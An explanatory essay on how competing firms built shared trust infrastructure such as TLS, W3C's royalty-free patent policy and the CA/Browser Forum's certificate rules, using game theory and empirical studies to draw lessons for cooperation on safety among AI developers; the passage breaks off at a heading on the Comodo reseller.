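# How competing technology firms came to build open shared trust infrastructure, and what that predicts for AI safety

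## What shared trust infrastructure is, and when theory expects rivals to build it

When someone opens a bank's website in Safari, Apple's browser, the bank's server sends back a digital certificate, a small signed file stating that a certain cryptographic key belongs to that website. Safari checks that the name on the certificate matches the address, that the certificate has not expired, and that the signature traces back to an organisation on a list that Apple maintains. The server then proves that it holds the secret half of the key, and the two sides set up an encrypted connection. Without the certificate, an eavesdropper between the customer and the bank could offer a different key and read everything despite the encryption.

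Google Trust Services may well have signed the certificate, and Google makes Chrome, Safari's main rival. Apple never investigated the bank, and Google's system did little more than confirm that whoever requested the certificate controlled the website. Apple and Google both vote in the industry forum that sets the rules for that check.

Trust infrastructure means the shared rules, software and organisations that let one party rely on a claim from another party it does not know. The claim may be that a key belongs to a website, that the person logging in owns the account, or that a photograph came from a particular camera. On the web, certificate authorities (CAs) issue certificates, and each maker of a browser or operating system decides through its own root program which CAs its software will trust. If Apple drops a CA, the CA can still issue certificates, but Safari users will see a warning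 page instead of the website, so few site owners will buy them. Apple is therefore a gatekeeper, meaning a firm that can make a rule-breaking product nearly worthless by refusing to accept it.

Much of this rests on open standards, which are published specifications that anyone may implement, usually without paying patent royalties. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes three meanings of "open." Users mean that rival systems work together, platform owners mean that outsiders may build add-ons, and standards professionals mean that an accredited body has endorsed the standard. Patents are the usual threat to openness. An essential patent claim is one that nobody can avoid when implementing the standard, so an owner who reveals it after everyone has built products can charge far more than the invention was worth beforehand. Standards bodies try to prevent this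 by requiring members to disclose such patents and license them on reasonable terms or, as the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has required since 2004, free of charge.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output, or dividing customers among themselves. It also forbids them from agreeing to shut a rival out of the market without a legitimate reason.

### Agreeing on a standard and keeping to a rule

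Rivals who want common infrastructure face two problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose two firms have each designed a certificate format. Either format would do, and both firms gain if their products work together, but each prefers its own because it has already built products around it. In each cell of the table, the first number is Firm 1's payoff and the second is Firm 2's. The amounts are illustrative.

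| | Firm 2 adopts format A | Firm 2 adopts format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts format A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 adopts format B** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, and Farrell and Simcoe use it as their basic model of how firms choose compatibility standards. Losing the argument (3) is much better than going separate ways (1). Almost any procedure will produce agreement when the gap between winning and losing is small, as it is here (a single point), but firms will fight when it is large. Farrell and Simcoe say the gap widens when a firm has products already in customers' hands, a head start in development, or patents it hopes to license. They add that firms like to standardise whatever complements their own products and to keep their options open where they have a technical edge.

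Now suppose the format is settled and two certificate authorities have agreed to verify that every applicant controls the website named in the application. Verification costs money and slows down sales. An authority that skips it saves the expense and wins customers, while both suffer the damage to public confidence.

| | Authority 2 verifies | Authority 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority 1 verifies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
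| **Authority 1 skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each authority gets one more point by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they could have had.

A published specification solves the problem of the two formats. Once Firm 2 expects everyone to use format A, switching to B would cut its payoff from 3 to 1, so nobody has to enforce the specification. It doesn't solve the problem of the two authorities, because even an authority that agrees with the rule gets a payoff of 4 by skipping verification and only 3 by doing it. Skipped verification is also harder to detect than a technical mistake. A browser that implements the encryption protocol wrongly fails to connect, and its maker finds out the same day, but a certificate issued without verification works as well as a properly verified one until somebody abuses it.

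In the second case, repeated interaction can sustain verification if the authorities care enough about future rounds and detect cheating soon enough. Each can threaten to stop verifying for good once it catches the other skipping. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each gives to the next round relative to this one. An authority that cheats for k rounds before anyone notices earns 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in every round after that. Verifying, which earns 3 per round, is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, which reduces to δᵏ ≥ ½. If cheating is detected after one round, δ need only be 0.5. If detection takes five rounds, δ has to be about 0.87. The slower the detection, the more weight the authorities must give to future rounds, and repetition doesn't help at all if nobody can detect violations.

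### Committees, markets and a mixture of the two

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) addresses the first problem by comparing two ways of settling on a standard. In a committee, the firms talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, a firm ships its preferred design without talking to the other and hopes the other will follow.

The committee works as a war of attrition. At each meeting a firm can insist on its own standard or give way. Giving way means accepting a payoff of 3 when the other firm might be about to concede, so both have reason to hold out, which makes committees slow. The market resembles a game in which two people can each grab a dollar from a table. Whoever grabs alone keeps it, but if both grab at once, both lose. Similarly, a firm that ships while the other is still waiting sets the standard, but if both ship at the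 same time, their products are incompatible. The advantage of shipping first makes markets faster than committees, but they end in incompatibility more often.

The payoffs in the table of formats can illustrate this. Suppose the two firms have two rounds, delay does not reduce their payoffs, and both randomise in the same way, as the symmetric equilibrium requires. A meeting settles nothing if both firms insist or both give way, and firms that have not agreed after two rounds go their own ways and get 1 point each. In the mixture of meetings and shipping, each round is a meeting followed, if it fails, by a chance to ship.

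| | Settled after round one, well or badly | Compatible in the end | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 72% | 63% | 2.58 |
| Committee | 43% | 70% | 2.75 |
| Mixture | 70% | 79% | 2.98 |

Farrell and Saloner prove the same pattern for their own model. The committee is slower than firms acting alone, but it reaches a common standard more often and produces a better result even when time has a value. Letting firms also act on their own while the committee meets improves the result further, because a firm that moves alone breaks a deadlock and the meetings leave fewer occasions for both firms to move at once. In the example, some of this gain also comes from having two chances to settle in each round. Farrell and Saloner add that the mixture behaves more like a pure committee the more coordination matters relative to conflict.

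Farrell and Simcoe see the same logic in "rough consensus and running code", the informal motto of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Another of their papers, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, examines what happens when firms know how good their own proposals are and outsiders do not. Delay is then useful because the firm with the better proposal holds out longer. Even so, a neutral party who knows nothing about the proposals can sometimes improve the outcome by breaking the deadlock instead of letting the firms wait each other out. A dominant browser maker could play a similar role, though it is seldom neutral.

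None of this theory says anything about cheating. It treats a standard, once chosen, as one that everybody will want to follow.

### What commercial stakes did to internet standards

If the gap between winning and losing causes delay, standard setting should have slowed down as the internet became a business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) tests this using IETF data from 1993 to 2003. Over that period, the IETF changed from a gathering of academic and government researchers into a place where Microsoft and AOL put forward rival proposals for instant messaging while competing for that market. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

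Simcoe assembled 2,601 draft proposals from 249 working groups. For each group he computed a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the commercial share of the organisations on its mailing list in the year before a draft was submitted. Groups with more commercial participants may also have harder problems to solve, so he used published IETF documents that were purely informational or experimental as a control group. These go through the same review as standards, often in the same groups, but carry no endorsement, so people have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe then estimated how much more the ratio delayed standards than it delayed these documents.

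Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The commercial share in the groups rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which added roughly eight months for a typical standard, in a process that averaged a little over two years. The effect is positive under every method, but its size varies. It falls to 5.4 days when the comparison is within a single working group, and rises to 12.3 when Simcoe corrects for the possibility that contested standards were relabelled as informational documents. The effect was strongest for protocols close to applications, where companies had products to protect, and weak or absent for the routing protocols underneath. In the version published in 2012, Simcoe still concludes that conflicts over who gains, brought on by commercialisation, explain the slowdown.

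Two of Simcoe's findings matter for later cases. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe's explanation is that such authors have little to trade, since a professor with a single proposal can't give way on one standard in return for something on another, as a company can. The second finding is that a substantial increase (one standard deviation) in the patents held by a group's participating firms added only about 20 days, which Simcoe could not distinguish from zero. This is a crude measure, because he counted whole portfolios rather than the few patents relevant to a given standard. The finding doesn't show that patents are harmless, but it gives no strong support to the view that they are what delays standards.

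Simcoe picked compatibility standards partly because they are self-enforcing, which let him study bargaining without worrying about cheating. Studying cheating requires looking at a different industry.

### A code of conduct without penalties

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care program in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the program a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

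The codes required firms to take certain actions but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Firms graded their own progress each year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

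Scholars disagreed about whether that could work. Optimists thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice would be enough. Pessimists expected dirty firms to join so they could hide among clean ones (adverse selection), and members to adopt the paperwork but skip the effort (moral hazard). In 2000 the management scholars King and Lenox tested both views in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

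Firms were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than their peers. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in yearly improvement on King and Lenox's scale was 0.045 for firms, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and 0.021 for plants. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

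This doesn't quite prove that the program did harm. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period, which left little to compare. Their models explain only a small part of the variation. Members may also have reported emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. And total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that over six years of a well-funded program there was no sign that members did better than firms that had promised nothing.

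King and Lenox trace the failure to the chemical firms' shared reputation. A trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution, whereas a fishing village that overfishes runs out of fish. Antitrust rules made matters worse, because they often limit the penalties that an association may impose on its members. King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which one detailed study judged highly successful. INPO had fewer members, regulation dampened competition between them, and a government agency with the power to close plants backed it. INPO twice passed its findings to that agency, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. King and Lenox suggest that a working scheme needs "informed outsiders", people who can see what each member does and have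 no stake in protecting it.

Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, which suggests that outside pressure drove these codes from the start. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that when an industry fails to govern itself, the cost often falls on all its members rather than on the firm at fault. Every firm therefore has a reason to want a scheme, but also a reason to leave the work to others. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs discipline their members through campaigning groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. By 2002, the chemical industry was telling critics that it had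 replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### The same question asked about AI developers

Three OpenAI researchers applied this reasoning to their own industry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They argue that the forces that normally push companies to make safe products are weak in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regulators also find it hard, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. If being first is also worth a lot, each company gains by spending a little less on safety than its rivals, and they all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. Speed also matters in the drug industry, but drug companies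 do not race in this way. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

They write the decision as a comparison. Let p be the probability, in one company's estimate, that the other will cooperate, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work. Cooperating is rational when

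p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff to a company that cooperates alone, c the payoff to one that cheats while the other cooperates, and d the payoff when both cheat. Five factors make cooperation more likely, one for each letter: high trust (a larger p), shared upside (a larger a), low exposure (a smaller loss at b), low advantage (a smaller c) and shared downside (a smaller d).

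The table of the two certificate authorities has a = 3, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 2. The left side is then 1 + 2p and the right side 2 + 2p, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. If a customer boycott or a fine cuts the reward for cheating alone from 4 to 2.5, the right side becomes 2 + 0.5p, and cooperation is the better choice once p exceeds two thirds. If a scandal would also ruin the market for everyone, so that mutual cheating yields 1 instead of 2, cooperation is the better choice at any p above zero. Urging firms to cooperate can change only p, so in a true prisoner's dilemma it achieves nothing until somebody has changed the payoffs.

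Askell and colleagues propose four ways to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: correct mistaken beliefs about rivals' intentions and about the risks, do joint research on safety problems, open more of the development process to outside scrutiny, and reward or punish behaviour directly. They want joint work to stay within antitrust law, and they stress that companies that agree not to compete on safety would still compete on everything else. Their main example of a company binding itself is OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI before OpenAI did.

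The argument is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges its limits. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not always true in other industries. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can cooperate to different degrees and may fall short unintentionally. It also assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. The paper concedes that this may not hold, and the detection calculations above suggest that much depends on it. Two of the paper's observations are discouraging for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Close competition among the leaders increases the reward for cheating, and very fast progress makes the contest more like a single round, leaving companies with less future benefit to protect.

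### Six conditions

These studies suggest when rivals will manage to build trust infrastructure and keep it trustworthy, but the evidence is limited. The two empirical studies cover one standards body and one trade association, and neither examines a case in which a gatekeeper could punish violators at will. The case for settling patents early rests more on bargaining theory than on Simcoe's data. It is also unclear whether a scheme needs every condition or whether strength in one can make up for the lack of another. INPO had a regulator behind it and little competition among its members, and nobody can say which of the two made it effective. The conditions below are therefore hypotheses. Evidence against them would include an effort that succeeded without one of the conditions or one that met them all and failed.

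- Shared loss: one firm's failure hurts all the others, including those that kept to the rules.
- Profit elsewhere: the members earn their money from something other than the shared part, so that none of them loses much when a rival's design wins.
- Settled patents: the members agree on the terms for essential patent claims before anyone has built products that depend on them.
- Checkable compliance: outsiders can verify whether a member follows the rules, without relying on its word.
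- Power to exclude: someone can shut out violators at little cost to itself.
- Outside pressure: a breach, a regulator or a common adversary forces the members to act when they would rather wait.

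## 1994 to 2004: Browser rivals, web encryption and the royalty-free patent rule

Netscape made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s and needed a way for shoppers to send card numbers over the internet without anyone reading them on the way. Its engineers designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol in which the browser and the server agree on secret keys and then encrypt what they exchange. The first version had cryptographic flaws, and Netscape never released it. The second shipped in 1995 and also had weaknesses. Microsoft, which was building Internet Explorer to take Netscape's market, revised SSL 2, added features and called the result Private Communication Technology (PCT). Netscape responded with SSL 3.0, a more thorough redesign.

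Microsoft (1996) announced that Internet Explorer 3.0 supported SSL 2.0 and 3.0 as well as its own PCT, so the browser's users could still reach websites that had chosen Netscape's protocol. Microsoft and Netscape were in the same position as the two format owners described earlier.

### How SSL and PCT became TLS

Netscape had already offered SSL to the IETF. In March 1995 its employee Jeff Treuhaft wrote to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, that the company would submit the protocol "without any strings, royalties, or other restrictions". Cerf commented that the eventual standard might not keep the name and might include ideas from other protocols (Treuhaft and Cerf, *SSL Protocol and the IETF*, 1995).

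A year later, Microsoft drafted a merger of the two protocols and showed it privately to Netscape and to Win Treese, the chair of the planned IETF working group. Jim Sanders, an engineer at Tandem Computers, had been surprised to hear commitments to a unified protocol at a meeting in Los Angeles on 6 March 1996, and he complained that these private dealings did not inspire confidence. Stephens (1996), a Microsoft program manager, replied that the aim was to deal with the two firms' differences quickly so that the normal process could go ahead. Elgamal (1996), Netscape's chief scientist, wrote more bluntly that Microsoft's changes either risked opening security holes or had nothing to do with the problem. The next day Fox (1996), a senior architect at Microsoft, explained that her company would rather have started from PCT but had based its draft on SSL 3.0, because insisting on PCT would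 have looked contentious and delayed a standard. Microsoft had conceded the main point by April, but it was still unsettled who would control later changes and which of PCT's features would survive.

Tim Dierks, who wrote the SSL 3.0 reference implementation under contract to Netscape, later recalled that people in the industry did not want two protocols. His employer, Consensus Development, therefore hosted a meeting at which Netscape and Microsoft agreed to let the IETF take over the protocol and standardise it in an open process. As part of the deal, Dierks said, the engineers had to make some changes to SSL 3.0 and rename it so that the IETF would not appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. He described the result, Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.0, as really SSL 3.1, and said the whole thing looked silly in retrospect.

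Documents from the time support the substance of this but show that the bargain took several months to reach. The meeting was probably the one in Palo Alto on 29 May 1996. Minutes by Stephens (1996) list 27 people, including eight from Netscape, three from Microsoft and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier as moderator. The group took SSL 3.0 as the base, accepted Microsoft's request for better error reporting and rejected its request to cover datagrams (messages sent without a guarantee of delivery). It made no recommendation on the name, although the mailing list had been using "TLS" since at least April.

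*Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF* (Treese, 1996) reports that the working group held its first official meeting on 24 June and adopted SSL 3.0 as its starting point. The group then missed its schedule, and in October *Busted TLS Schedule, and a Proposal for Closure* (Allen, 1996) suggested ratifying a tidied SSL 3.0 first and leaving both companies' additions for a later version. Treese made Allen and Dierks the editors in November. About 300 people came to the December meeting, where Dierks presented a text that was essentially SSL 3.0 with ten changes. Some participants disputed that the changes were minor. *TLS WG Minutes* (Thayer and Zamick, 1996) records that the IETF's security director, Jeff Schiller, then said somewhat sternly that the IETF's leadership could disband a group that made no progress. The objectors withdrew, and the group agreed unanimously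 to go ahead.

The group issued its last call for comments on 11 March 1997 (W3C mailing-list archive, 1997), but the IETF did not publish TLS 1.0, as RFC 2246, until January 1999. *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999) describes the differences from SSL 3.0 as "not dramatic", but large enough that the two could not work together unless the TLS software fell back to SSL 3.0.

A patent dispute during that 22-month gap may explain part of it. Netscape had applied for a patent on SSL on 25 August 1995, five months after promising no strings attached, and received it on 12 August 1997, according to a record quoted by Ylonen (1997). Ben Laurie, a developer of the Apache web server, complained that Elgamal had helped set up the TLS effort and had a duty to disclose the application. Laurie quotes a Netscape engineer's promise that the company would try to do whatever it took for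 TLS to go forward. Netscape then offered a free licence to anyone who agreed not to assert patents against it or others for implementing SSL or TLS. Both companies had been shipping SSL for over a year by then, so the good outcome depended on Netscape wanting adoption more than royalties.

### W3C and its path to a standard

Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which made it free for anyone to use in April 1993. He founded W3C at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 1994 to keep the Web's common formats from splitting. For its first decades W3C was not a legal entity, and research institutions in the United States, France and Japan ran it jointly. Its money came mainly from annual membership fees, which were higher for large companies than for small ones and non-profits, so rival companies were funding a neutral staff that none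 of them employed.

A W3C standard is called a Recommendation. Under the process in force in 2004, members first reviewed a charter defining a working group's task. The group published successive working drafts, then a "last call" draft, and had to answer comments on it. Developers then implemented the specification in software during a trial period. W3C preferred every feature to have two implementations that worked with each other, because this exposes ambiguous passages in the specification. All the members then reviewed the text, and the Director, Berners-Lee, made the final decision.

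Working groups were supposed to decide by consensus, meaning substantial support and no formal objection. A dissenter could file a formal objection with reasons. The Director had to consider it but could still approve the text.

### The dispute over royalties

W3C had no licensing rule in its early years, and many developers wrongly assumed that its standards came with free patent licences. The danger became clear with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format in which websites could state their privacy practices, when a company that had taken part in the working group claimed a patent and development stopped. According to *W3C's Response to Public Comments on the Patent Policy Framework Working Draft* (Daly, 2001), W3C had to appeal for evidence of earlier inventions and commission an analysis, which concluded in October 1999 that P3P did not infringe the patent.

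W3C began work on a patent policy that same month. *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001), the first public draft, appeared on 16 August 2001. People from Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips, Apple and W3C itself wrote it. Each working group would choose in its charter between royalty-free licensing and "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND) terms, under which a patent holder must license everyone but may charge. Every W3C member would owe at least a RAND licence unless it opted out for particular patents. The draft set out the disagreement behind this compromise. Some members pointed out that telephones and consumer electronics had flourished on royalty-bearing standards. Others thought those industries' licensing model would not work for the Web, which was too different because it had many small and scattered developers.

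Hardly anyone outside W3C noticed until 30 September, the last day for comments, when the news site Linux Today ran an article about it. W3C then extended the deadline to 11 October. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) cites message numbers above 750 for September and above 1,500 for October, and only a handful of the comments it describes favour RAND. Developers of open-source software, which anyone may copy and pass on, were the most alarmed, since a programmer who gives software away has no sales from which to pay a fee per copy. The number of messages overstates the informed opposition, because some were form letters and some came from people who thought they would have to pay to browse the Web.

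W3C nevertheless invited open-source representatives into the working group, published the minutes of its meetings, and in February 2002 removed the RAND option from the draft. Many members still wanted a way to use technology available only for a fee, according to W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Releases New Draft of Patent Policy* (2002). They got a narrow exception. Berners-Lee approved the policy in May 2003, with more support from members than any recent technical Recommendation had received. The version of 5 February 2004 changed only links and an administrative detail.

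### What a participant promises

A company that joins a W3C working group agrees to license any patent claims it holds that are essential to that group's standard, free of charge, to anyone in the world (W3C, 2004). The agreement doesn't cover the rest of the company's patent portfolio. It lasts for the life of the patents, even if the company later leaves W3C.

The patent holder may attach two conditions to the licence that matter for the bargaining. It may require users to grant it a free licence to any essential claims they own, and it may suspend the licence of anyone who sues it over claims essential to a W3C standard.

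A participant that wants to keep a particular patent out of the promise has a limited time to do so, starting when the group publishes its first public working draft.

| Time limit | What the participant may do |
|---|---|
| 90 days after the first draft | Resign and owe no licence at all |
| 150 days after the first draft | Name specific claims it refuses to license, and stay in the group |
| 60 days after the last-call draft | Exclude claims that became essential only because of material added after the first 90 days |

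If the first draft appears on 1 March, the first two deadlines are 30 May and 29 July. In practice, a participant that does not exclude a patent claim by the deadline has agreed to license it. A company that resigns after day 90 must still grant licences for the latest draft published before it left, except on claims it validly excluded. Companies have longer to exclude unpublished patent applications, until 60 days after last call, but they must disclose the application or identify the parts of the standard it covers.

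When W3C learns of an essential patent claim that is not available for free, it sets up a Patent Advisory Group, a temporary committee drawn largely from the members in the affected working group and supported by W3C's lawyers. It may find that the problem has gone away, seek further legal analysis, or tell the engineers to design around the patent. It may also propose ending the work or withdrawing a published standard. It may propose accepting a fee only after trying the milder remedies. That proposal needs consensus within the committee, followed by public comment, a review by all members and the Director's decision.

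The final policy imposes stricter obligations than the 2001 draft, but on fewer firms. Its weak point is that it requires little of firms that never joined the working group. A W3C member outside the group doesn't have to license its patents, and it must disclose a patent only if someone at the company receives a request and actually knows of a patent they believe is essential. Nobody has to search the company's files. A firm outside W3C has no duty to license or disclose.

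### Joining or staying out: an example

Suppose a company sells server software and holds a patent that a new draft standard would infringe. To use invented figures, a standard completed on time would bring the company $10 million in product profit, or $8 million if the working group has to design around the patent and finishes late. A seat in the group is worth another $1 million because the company can steer the design. If the patent stayed in the finished standard, the company could collect $6 million in royalties.

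Joining W3C and licensing the patent for free yields $11 million. Joining and excluding the patent yields $9 million, because the group then knows about the patent and will design around it. Staying outside, keeping quiet and demanding royalties later yields $16 million if the company can keep selling its product. But if its rivals also hold essential patents and license them only to firms that license back, they can refuse the company a licence. If it then has to withdraw its product, only the $6 million is left, and joining is clearly better.

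If the rivals hold no such patents, the company's main worry is that the working group will find its patent in time to avoid it. Let p be the chance that this happens. Staying out is then worth 16(1 − p) + 8p, or 16 − 8p, which exceeds 11 whenever p is below 0.625. A firm that sells no products and relies on licence fees has even less reason to join, since it gains nothing by joining and may gain $6 million by waiting. The policy works best on companies that need the standard themselves and have patent-holding rivals who need it too.

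A similar choice arose while W3C was finishing the policy. *The Royalty-Frees Have It at W3C* (2002) reported that in November 2002 two software companies, Epicentric and webMethods, were reluctant to free patents they thought overlapped with SOAP 1.2, a format for messages between programs. *W3C Publishes Patent Policy Draft* (Boulton, 2003) says the protest held up the standard. W3C issued it as a Recommendation in June 2003.

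### Whether free licensing drives inventors away

Daniel Weitzner, the W3C official who chaired the patent group, had defended the RAND option in Slashdot's *W3C's RAND Point Man Responds*, arguing that a ban on fees would deny the Web the best technology available. The argument is reasonable, because a firm that expects to recover its research costs through licences has little reason to bring an invention to a body that requires it to give those licences away. In the decision quoted by Cover Pages (2003), Berners-Lee accepted that some companies could see the royalty-free policy as a threat to their business models, but replied that a larger Web would give them more opportunity to earn money from applications built on top of it, including from patents.

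The evidence is thin on both sides. W3C reported over 500 members in February 2002 and more than 400 in May 2003, but the technology industry was in a slump and the policy was not yet in force. Philips, whose employee co-wrote the 2001 draft, is not among the participants named in W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy* (2003), which may reflect discontent or just a change of staff. Microsoft, IBM, Nokia and Motorola, all with large patent portfolios, are named. Large technology firms later wrote Web Authentication, the standard behind passkeys, under W3C's royalty-free rules, and groups formed later outside W3C borrowed its patent terms. So the policy did not drive all the large firms away. It is much harder to tell whether it kept good inventions out, because a firm that stays away leaves no record of what it would have offered.

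### Which conditions held

| Condition | SSL, PCT and TLS | W3C's patent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Partly: a split would have hurt both firms | Yes: one company's claim halted P3P for everyone |
| Profit elsewhere | Yes: both firms sold software, not the protocol | Yes for most members, no for firms living on licences |
| Settled patents | No: Netscape's terms came after the products | Yes from 2004, but only among participants |
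| Checkable compliance | Yes: faulty software fails to connect | Partly: exclusions are public, hidden patents are not |
| Power to exclude | No | Partly: W3C can withhold a standard but cannot stop an outsider's claim |
| Outside pressure | Yes: other firms and the IETF's leadership | Yes: the P3P claim and the public comments |

TLS succeeded without two of the conditions, the power to exclude and a formal agreement on patents. It had little need of the first, since a compatibility standard largely enforces itself. The lack of a patent agreement is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Netscape applied for a patent despite its promise of 1995, and nothing in the IETF's rules obliged it to license for free, so the promise seems a weak substitute for a formal agreement. Profit elsewhere seems to have mattered more, because it meant Microsoft had little to lose by conceding and Netscape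 by being generous.

Neither agreement dealt with the certificate authorities. TLS lets a browser check a certificate, but Dierks and Allen left software makers and users to decide which authorities to trust, and warned that "a dishonest certificate authority can do tremendous damage".

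## 2005 to 2012: Certificate authorities and browsers write common rules

Any certificate authority that a browser trusted could issue a certificate for any website. Even if Google bought its certificates from a company it had vetted, browsers would also accept a google.com certificate from an authority Google had never dealt with. An attacker who wanted to impersonate Google needed to deceive or break into only one authority, and could pick the weakest.

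Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues estimated in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* that 200 to 300 organisations in more than 50 countries could issue certificates that browsers trusted. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 authorities each have an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If one authority spends enough to halve its own risk, that figure falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. If all 200 halve their risk, it falls to 63%. The loss is shared, as the first of the six conditions requires, but no authority gains much by reducing it alone.

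### What buyers were paying for

When products are interchangeable and buyers cannot judge their quality, sellers tend to compete on price and cut costs where nobody can see. Many observers thought certificate sellers were in this race to the bottom. Asghari and colleagues tested this with about 1.5 million valid certificates, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected by scanning the internet's public addresses in December 2010. They added prices listed on sellers' websites in February 2013.

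| Type of certificate | What the authority checks | Price range per year | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Validated | The applicant controls the website's domain name | $0 to $249 | $81 |
| Organization Validated | The domain name and the organisation behind it | $38 to $1,172 | $258 |
| Extended Validation | The same, under a stricter common procedure | $100 to $1,520 | $622 |

The study found no race to the bottom. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo held more than three quarters of the market, and expensive brands outsold cheap ones. GoDaddy's Extended Validation certificates cost about a tenth of what the market leaders charged, yet won only about 5% of that segment. GoDaddy's cheap domain-validated certificates were the exception, with 40% of their segment, perhaps because GoDaddy could sell them along with web hosting.

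Besides a signature, large customers wanted software to manage thousands of certificates, a brand that would protect them from blame if something went wrong, and an authority too big for browser makers to remove. The evidence for these motives is anecdotal and comes from conversations with a few corporate buyers. The figures also probably overstate the price gaps, because they leave out discounts and resellers, one of which charged a quarter of the list price. Whatever the exact prices, buyers could not tell how secure an authority was, so their willingness to pay for security gave the authorities little reason to provide it.

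The authorities also failed the condition of profit elsewhere, because checking applicants was the service they sold. Browser makers met it.

### The Forum and its premium certificate

In 2005 Melih Abdulhayoglu of Comodo organised a meeting of certificate authorities and browser makers in New York. Two more meetings followed that year, and the group became the CA/Browser Forum. The forum first produced guidelines for Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which it adopted in June 2007. An authority takes extra steps to verify the organisation behind a website before issuing an EV certificate, and the browser shows this, for example by turning the address bar green.

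The prices in the table suggest what certificate authorities hoped to gain. No authority could have created this product alone, because only browser makers could change the address bar, and they had little reason to do so for a label that each authority defined differently.

EV's security benefit was less clear. An attacker with a false domain-validated certificate could still get a working padlock, so EV protected visitors only if they noticed that the usual green was missing. Website owners don't seem to have counted on that. Asghari and colleagues found that EV certificates made up 6.8% of the certificates at the thousand most visited sites and 8.5% at the top 500,000. EV was no more common at the busiest sites, even though they had the most to lose from impersonation. Asghari and colleagues add that users rarely know or care which authority issued a certificate.

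### Common rules for every certificate

EV did not cover ordinary certificates, which were the ones an attacker would want. The Forum began work on minimum rules for all certificates around 2009. In *CABForum Minimum Requirements*, Markham (2010) told Mozilla's security mailing list in September 2010 that the work had recently resumed and had reached Draft 16. Some members were not used to working in the open and feared news stories about half-finished ideas, so Markham offered to email the draft to anyone who asked, on condition that they quote only the relevant parts. He warned that the Forum might never issue the rules.

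Certificate authorities had a commercial reason to want common rules. The security blog ritter.vg reported in 2011, citing three sources, that authorities would accept costlier and more burdensome verification only if the whole industry had to do it. They could not take on an expense that their competitors could skip. The sources were describing their own experience of the prisoner's dilemma that the two certificate authorities faced. Common rules would also reduce paperwork. SecurityWeek quoted the chief executive of QuoVadis, a certificate authority, as saying that authorities previously had to interpret overlapping standards from software makers, regulators and auditors.

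### The Comodo reseller

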